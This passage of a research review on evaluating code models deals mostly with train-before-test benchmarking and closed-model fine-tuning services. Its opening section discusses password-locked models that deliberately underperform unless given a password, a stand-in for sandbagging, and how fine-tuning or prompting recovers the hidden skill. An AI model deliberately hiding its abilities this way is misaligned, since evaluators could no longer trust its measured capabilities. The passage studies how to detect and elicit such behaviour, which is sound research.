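An ordinary model has no password, and nobody has trained it to do badly. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about the benign failures of such a model than about sandbagging. Their main reason is that the hidden answers in a locked model are unusually prominent. Half of its last round of training consisted of giving good answers to exactly this kind of problem, so a few examples can bring them back. An ordinary model's training might have included the relevant skill only occasionally and in a different form, so the model could need many more examples.

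The lock may also be shallow. In their toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned the task first and were locked afterwards. The number of demonstrations was still small, but the models were tiny. On some tasks, even training on the weak model's own bad answers raised a locked model's score slightly, which suggests that almost any further training can loosen such a lock.

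An installed lock, however, may be harder to overcome by prompting than an ordinary failure. The locked model has learned to answer badly unless the prompt contains the password. A code model that fails because the prompt left out a function name has not learned to answer badly, and adding the name would fix the problem.

Tests on locked models may therefore exaggerate the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting, by making fine-tuning look too efficient and prompting too weak. The ranking from *The Elicitation Game* does not establish that a prompted closed model is hiding a similar amount of coding ability. Le and colleagues also found that hiding an ability by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left different traces inside a model, so results can't safely be carried over even from one kind of installed lock to another.

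### Falls in score on altered problems

A model that does worse on altered programming problems may be unable to interpret damaged descriptions, or it may have that ability but not show it under the prompting or fine-tuning used to test it. The large gain from clean fine-tuning in the 2026 experiments fits the second explanation, but those models also learned a format, which may account for some of the gain.

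*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) proposes a test for language tasks that addresses the same question. The researcher trains a model on a small number of examples from a difficult test set and then checks its performance on both the original and the difficult tests:

| Result after the training | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|
| The model does well on both tests | The original training data lacked variety |
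| It still does badly on the difficult test | The model has a real weakness |
| It gets worse on the original test | The difficult examples conflict with the original ones |

For altered code, the result in the first row would not prove that the model could handle the alterations before the training, because the training might have taught it to. If software always makes its typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters, a model could learn to undo that one change and still fail on errors made by people. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) describes a similar concern about earlier work on question answering, where the extra training may have fitted a model to quirks of the difficult test set.

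The training can also hurt performance. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes training a table-reasoning model on 100 to 300 altered examples. The model's scores rose on altered tests but fell on the original tests. This trade-off may be milder for code, because many of those alterations changed the correct answer, and a perturbation of a programming problem should not.

Needing only a little fine-tuning data is thus only weak evidence that a model already had a robustness skill. Sampling the model repeatedly before any training can add to that evidence. In the 2023 study by Mouselinos and colleagues, renaming functions hardly changed Codex's pass@100, so Codex could evidently still solve nearly all of the same problems, but less reliably. CodeParrot's pass@100 fell by 30%, so it could no longer solve some problems even in 100 attempts. Prompting alone revealed this difference,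 and the same check works on any closed model that allows enough attempts.

A locked model could provide a more direct test. Researchers could train a code model to handle typing errors and rewording only when a password is present, while leaving its performance on the original problems unchanged. Suppose it solved 40% of the original problems either way, and 38% of the altered ones with the password but 20% without it. Its relative degradation would be 0.05 with the password and 0.50 without, and the researchers would know that the difference was hidden skill. They could then try a few-shot prompt, clean fine-tuning or perturbation-aware fine-tuning on the locked model and see how far each reduced the degradation from 0.50. None of the studies of locked models has tried this with altered problems.

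## Giving every model the same training before the test

A comparison may be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt, because developers have prepared their models for the test to different degrees. Outsiders usually can't measure or undo that preparation. In train-before-test, researchers try to make it irrelevant by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing scores.

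### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes how developers use knowledge of a test when they train a model. A developer might add questions and answers to the model's general training, or choose between collections of web text by checking which raises benchmark scores. Neither practice is cheating, but both can raise a score even if the model has never seen the test questions.

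They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights on MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models that had used different amounts of computation in training, they fitted

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N

Here C is the computation, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. So θ is the average lead of the newer models over older ones with the same computation.

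The newer models led the older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the newer and older models were within about half a point of each other on both tests, and the difference was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received much similar training.

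As a check, the researchers created a lead on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. When they trained both the copies and the originals further on the same data, the lead almost disappeared.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests that usually score a model by which answer it finds most probable as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Removing the list from MMLU cut their lead to less than a point. The newer models were evidently better at choosing from a list of options, but did not necessarily know more.

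Giving every model the same training changed the evidence for emergent abilities, which seem absent from small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. On MMLU, the older models did better than guessing only from about the size of Pythia-6.9B. After training on 64,000 practice questions, they did so from the size of Pythia-410M, which has about one-seventeenth as many weights. Accuracy also rose much more smoothly with computation, so the abrupt jump came partly from smaller models' unfamiliarity with the task.

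The method worked less well on some harder tests. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, but most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant. The training data therefore has to match the test's format quite closely. There also has to be enough of it for scores to level off, or a model that started with more practice will stay ahead.

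### Whether benchmarks agree on the ranking

If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make different benchmarks rank models more alike. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

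A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they agree on half the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

The robustness scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 provide a small example. The table ranks their five models by pass@1, using the 32-bit version of CodeLlama:

| Model | Original problems, no fine-tuning | Altered problems, no fine-tuning | Original problems, clean fine-tuning | Altered problems, clean fine-tuning |
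|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| CodeGen-2B | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Five models make ten pairs. Without fine-tuning, three pairs, all involving CodeGen, are ordered differently on the original and altered problems, so tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. After clean fine-tuning, the two rankings are identical and tau is 1.

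Zhang and colleagues gave 61 open-weight models the same training before testing them on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark with LoRA, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two typical benchmarks ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before the fine-tuning and 12% after it.

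Putting five solved examples in every prompt instead of fine-tuning raised agreement to 0.61. That increase was a little over a third of the one from fine-tuning.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning did not create this agreement artificially. Ranking the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning gave much the same order as ranking them by their benchmark scores afterward, with an average tau of 0.78. The correlation was weaker, at 0.51, for models already trained to follow instructions. This limits studies of closed models, which have usually had such training.

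Much of the agreement also comes from large models beating small ones. Fine-tuning raised tau only from 0.19 to 0.28 among models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and from 0.15 to 0.43 among those with 9 to 10 billion. For two models of similar size, the winner may still depend on the benchmark.

None of the 24 benchmarks involves writing code. They cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and in all but two the model only chooses between given answers. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which rules out HumanEval, which has no training set, and MBPP, which has only 974 problems in total. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test code writing either.

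The five-model table is therefore weak evidence, though it is some of the closest for code. CodeGen beat CodeLlama to second place on the altered problems by about two problems, and a format fault may have caused most of the untuned models' losses. A stable ranking by score also doesn't show which model is more robust. After clean fine-tuning, CodeGen came last on both sets of problems but had the lowest RD of the five.

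### Training on the test questions without their answers

Suitable training data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections. Its accuracy on one test varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

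Their alternative, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself and has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer and receives a reward when it answers correctly. This teaches it the format.
2. The model answers each test question 32 times. The most common answer counts as correct, and the training rewards the attempts that match it.

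The method needs access to the model's weights, one labelled example, the test questions, and answers that software can easily compare. It doesn't need a training set or the answers to the other test questions. On GSM8K, the whole process took 6.6 times as long as testing a small model directly, while ordinary fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long.

The first stage can be essential. On a test of medical diagnosis, one model that skipped it ended up diagnosing appendicitis 99.93% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority, so it gets the full reward whether or not the answer is right.

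Training on the test questions might also overfit a model to them. To check, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of a mathematics test and scored them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so overfitting doesn't seem to have been a serious problem.

Wang and Heckel then compared the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average when tested directly. Once every model had gone through the two stages, that lead almost disappeared. The direct scores came from earlier papers, so differences in test conditions may account for part of the 27 points.

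A Llama model gives a more extreme example. Its base version scored 0.6% on a mathematics test, and a fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After the two stages of training, the base version scored 40.5% and the fine-tuned version scored 46.3%. This training included only one correct answer for the base version, which could therefore probably already do most of the mathematics and had failed for other reasons, such as the format of its answers.

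Some advantages remained after every model received the same training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the output of a stronger model, still scored higher than the base model. This makes the method more credible, since it would be of little use if it made every model score the same.

Wang and Heckel say that majority voting doesn't suit code generation. Two correct programs can look different, so counting identical answers doesn't work. Researchers could instead run the programs and compare their outputs, much as CodeT does to select a program. But on altered problems, most of the programs might reflect the same misreading. If a repeated word led a model to ignore an instruction about upper and lower case in most of its attempts, the training would reward that mistake. Rewarding programs that pass the benchmark's tests would avoid this, but the model would then be training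 on the tests later used to score it.

### The case for testing models as released

Most people use a model as its owner released it. If a closed model handles typing errors well because its developer trained it on millions of messy requests, its users benefit from that training. Giving every model similar training before the test would hide a real advantage. On this view, direct evaluation is the right test, and few users need the comparison that train-before-test provides.

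Zhang and colleagues argue that direct scores show how ready a model is for use, while scores after training show what it could achieve once adapted. They don't propose to replace direct evaluation. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang recommends direct scores to people who will use a model immediately and scores after training to those who plan to fine-tune it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that people rarely use base models without adapting them first.

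This reply seems right, so the choice of test depends on the claim. To show that one released model handles badly worded requests better than another, a researcher should test both as released. Train-before-test could mislead users here. Clean fine-tuning cut the average RD in the 2026 robustness study from 0.78 to 0.13, so users who saw only the scores after training would not know how badly the untuned models did.

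If a researcher claims that one model is more robust because of its size or design, unequal training could also explain the difference. Giving every model the same training helps to rule that out.

The objection doesn't justify comparing a prompted closed model with a fine-tuned open one. Fine-tuning changes the open model, so the study tests only the closed model in the form its developer released to users.

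### Which closed models outsiders can fine-tune

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, and they blame the companies for this. Outsiders have some access through paid services, but much of it is restricted or about to end.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 2026, and since July, only customers who have recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to train another. Those customers lose the option on January 6, 2027. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants stop working on January 14, when OpenAI withdraws the underlying models. It recommends replacing them all with a GPT-6 model.

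OpenAI also offered reinforcement fine-tuning. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a procedure that gives each answer a numerical score. The service samples several answers per prompt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. This could suit programming problems, since a grader could reward programs that pass tests. But the service supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of that model.

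Microsoft sells access to OpenAI models separately and sets its own terms. It expanded training for o4-mini in April 2026 and announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, with restricted access, in May. It also extended training for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but only for current customers (*Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, 2026). A model that can no longer be fine-tuned at OpenAI may therefore still be tunable at Microsoft for customers who qualify.

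Google offers supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples with answers, for some Gemini models. In 2025, Google Cloud's list of these models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google doesn't always make newer models tunable before it shuts down older ones. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer with a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro faced its shutdown in June 2026 and had no tunable Gemini 3 model to move to at that point.

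Open-weight models are becoming easier to fine-tune. In 2026, AWS announced supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 more of these models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on hardware that customers don't have to manage (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*). Mouselinos and colleagues lacked the hardware to train a large open-weight model in 2023, but researchers in that position can now rent the training for many such models.

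### What a fine-tuning service hides

A researcher who fine-tunes a closed model through a service doesn't know exactly what the training starts from. Enough further training can make up for unequal practice at a task, but it doesn't make a model forget any test problems it memorised earlier. Those problems could still inflate its RD.

The training method is partly hidden too. OpenAI lets customers set the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Those settings don't show whether the service uses full fine-tuning or LoRA. Google Cloud says its tuning combines newly learned parameters with the original model, which sounds more like LoRA.

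Training settings can change the result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the learning rate mattered far more than any other setting. Their usual rate made several models worse, including Llama 3 8B, so they used a rate ten times lower for those. Giving every model the same training may therefore require different settings for different models, which a fine-tuning service may not allow.

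A model's owner may also screen the data that customers upload. Screening should rarely reject ordinary programming exercises, but a filter that removed garbled text would remove some of the altered problems. If the service didn't report which items it had dropped, the researcher couldn't confirm that both models had trained on the same data.

### Whether a service would make the comparison fair

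A fine-tuning service from the closed model's owner would make a comparison on altered code fairer, because researchers could test both models after fine-tuning instead of comparing a prompted model with a trained one. The comparison would still not be fully matched, because the owner's training method would differ from the one used on the open model.

Comparing two copies of the closed model would be more reliable. A researcher could fine-tune one copy on clean problems and the other on altered ones, using the same service and settings. The hidden details would be the same for both copies, so any difference in their scores would come mostly from the training data, apart from random variation between runs. This would show whether perturbation-aware fine-tuning helps that model, but not exactly how the model compares with an open one.

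The researcher would also have to decide what counts as the same training. Clean fine-tuning trains every model to write functions without deliberately including altered problems, so the test measures how well each model handles the alterations. Training on altered problems is closer to the original idea of train-before-test, because it trains every model on the exact task in the test. But it could remove most of the differences in robustness that the researcher wanted to measure.

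Giving every model the same training takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 GPU hours on fine-tuning and 400 on testing. For a closed model, the cost depends largely on how many tokens it trains on. Suppose a researcher trained one for two passes over the 30,087 instructions of Liu and colleagues, at 150 tokens each. That run would process about 9 million tokens. Three runs on clean data and three on altered data would process about 54 million, not counting trials of different settings. Testing the six resulting versions on 164 problems at four perturbation levels, with one program per problem and 300 tokens for each, would take about 1.2 million.

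A customer who still has access could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in December 2026, but would have only until mid-January to finish testing it. After that, nobody could rerun the fine-tuned model on new alterations or check a surprising result, but anyone with a copy of the open-weight model could still do both.
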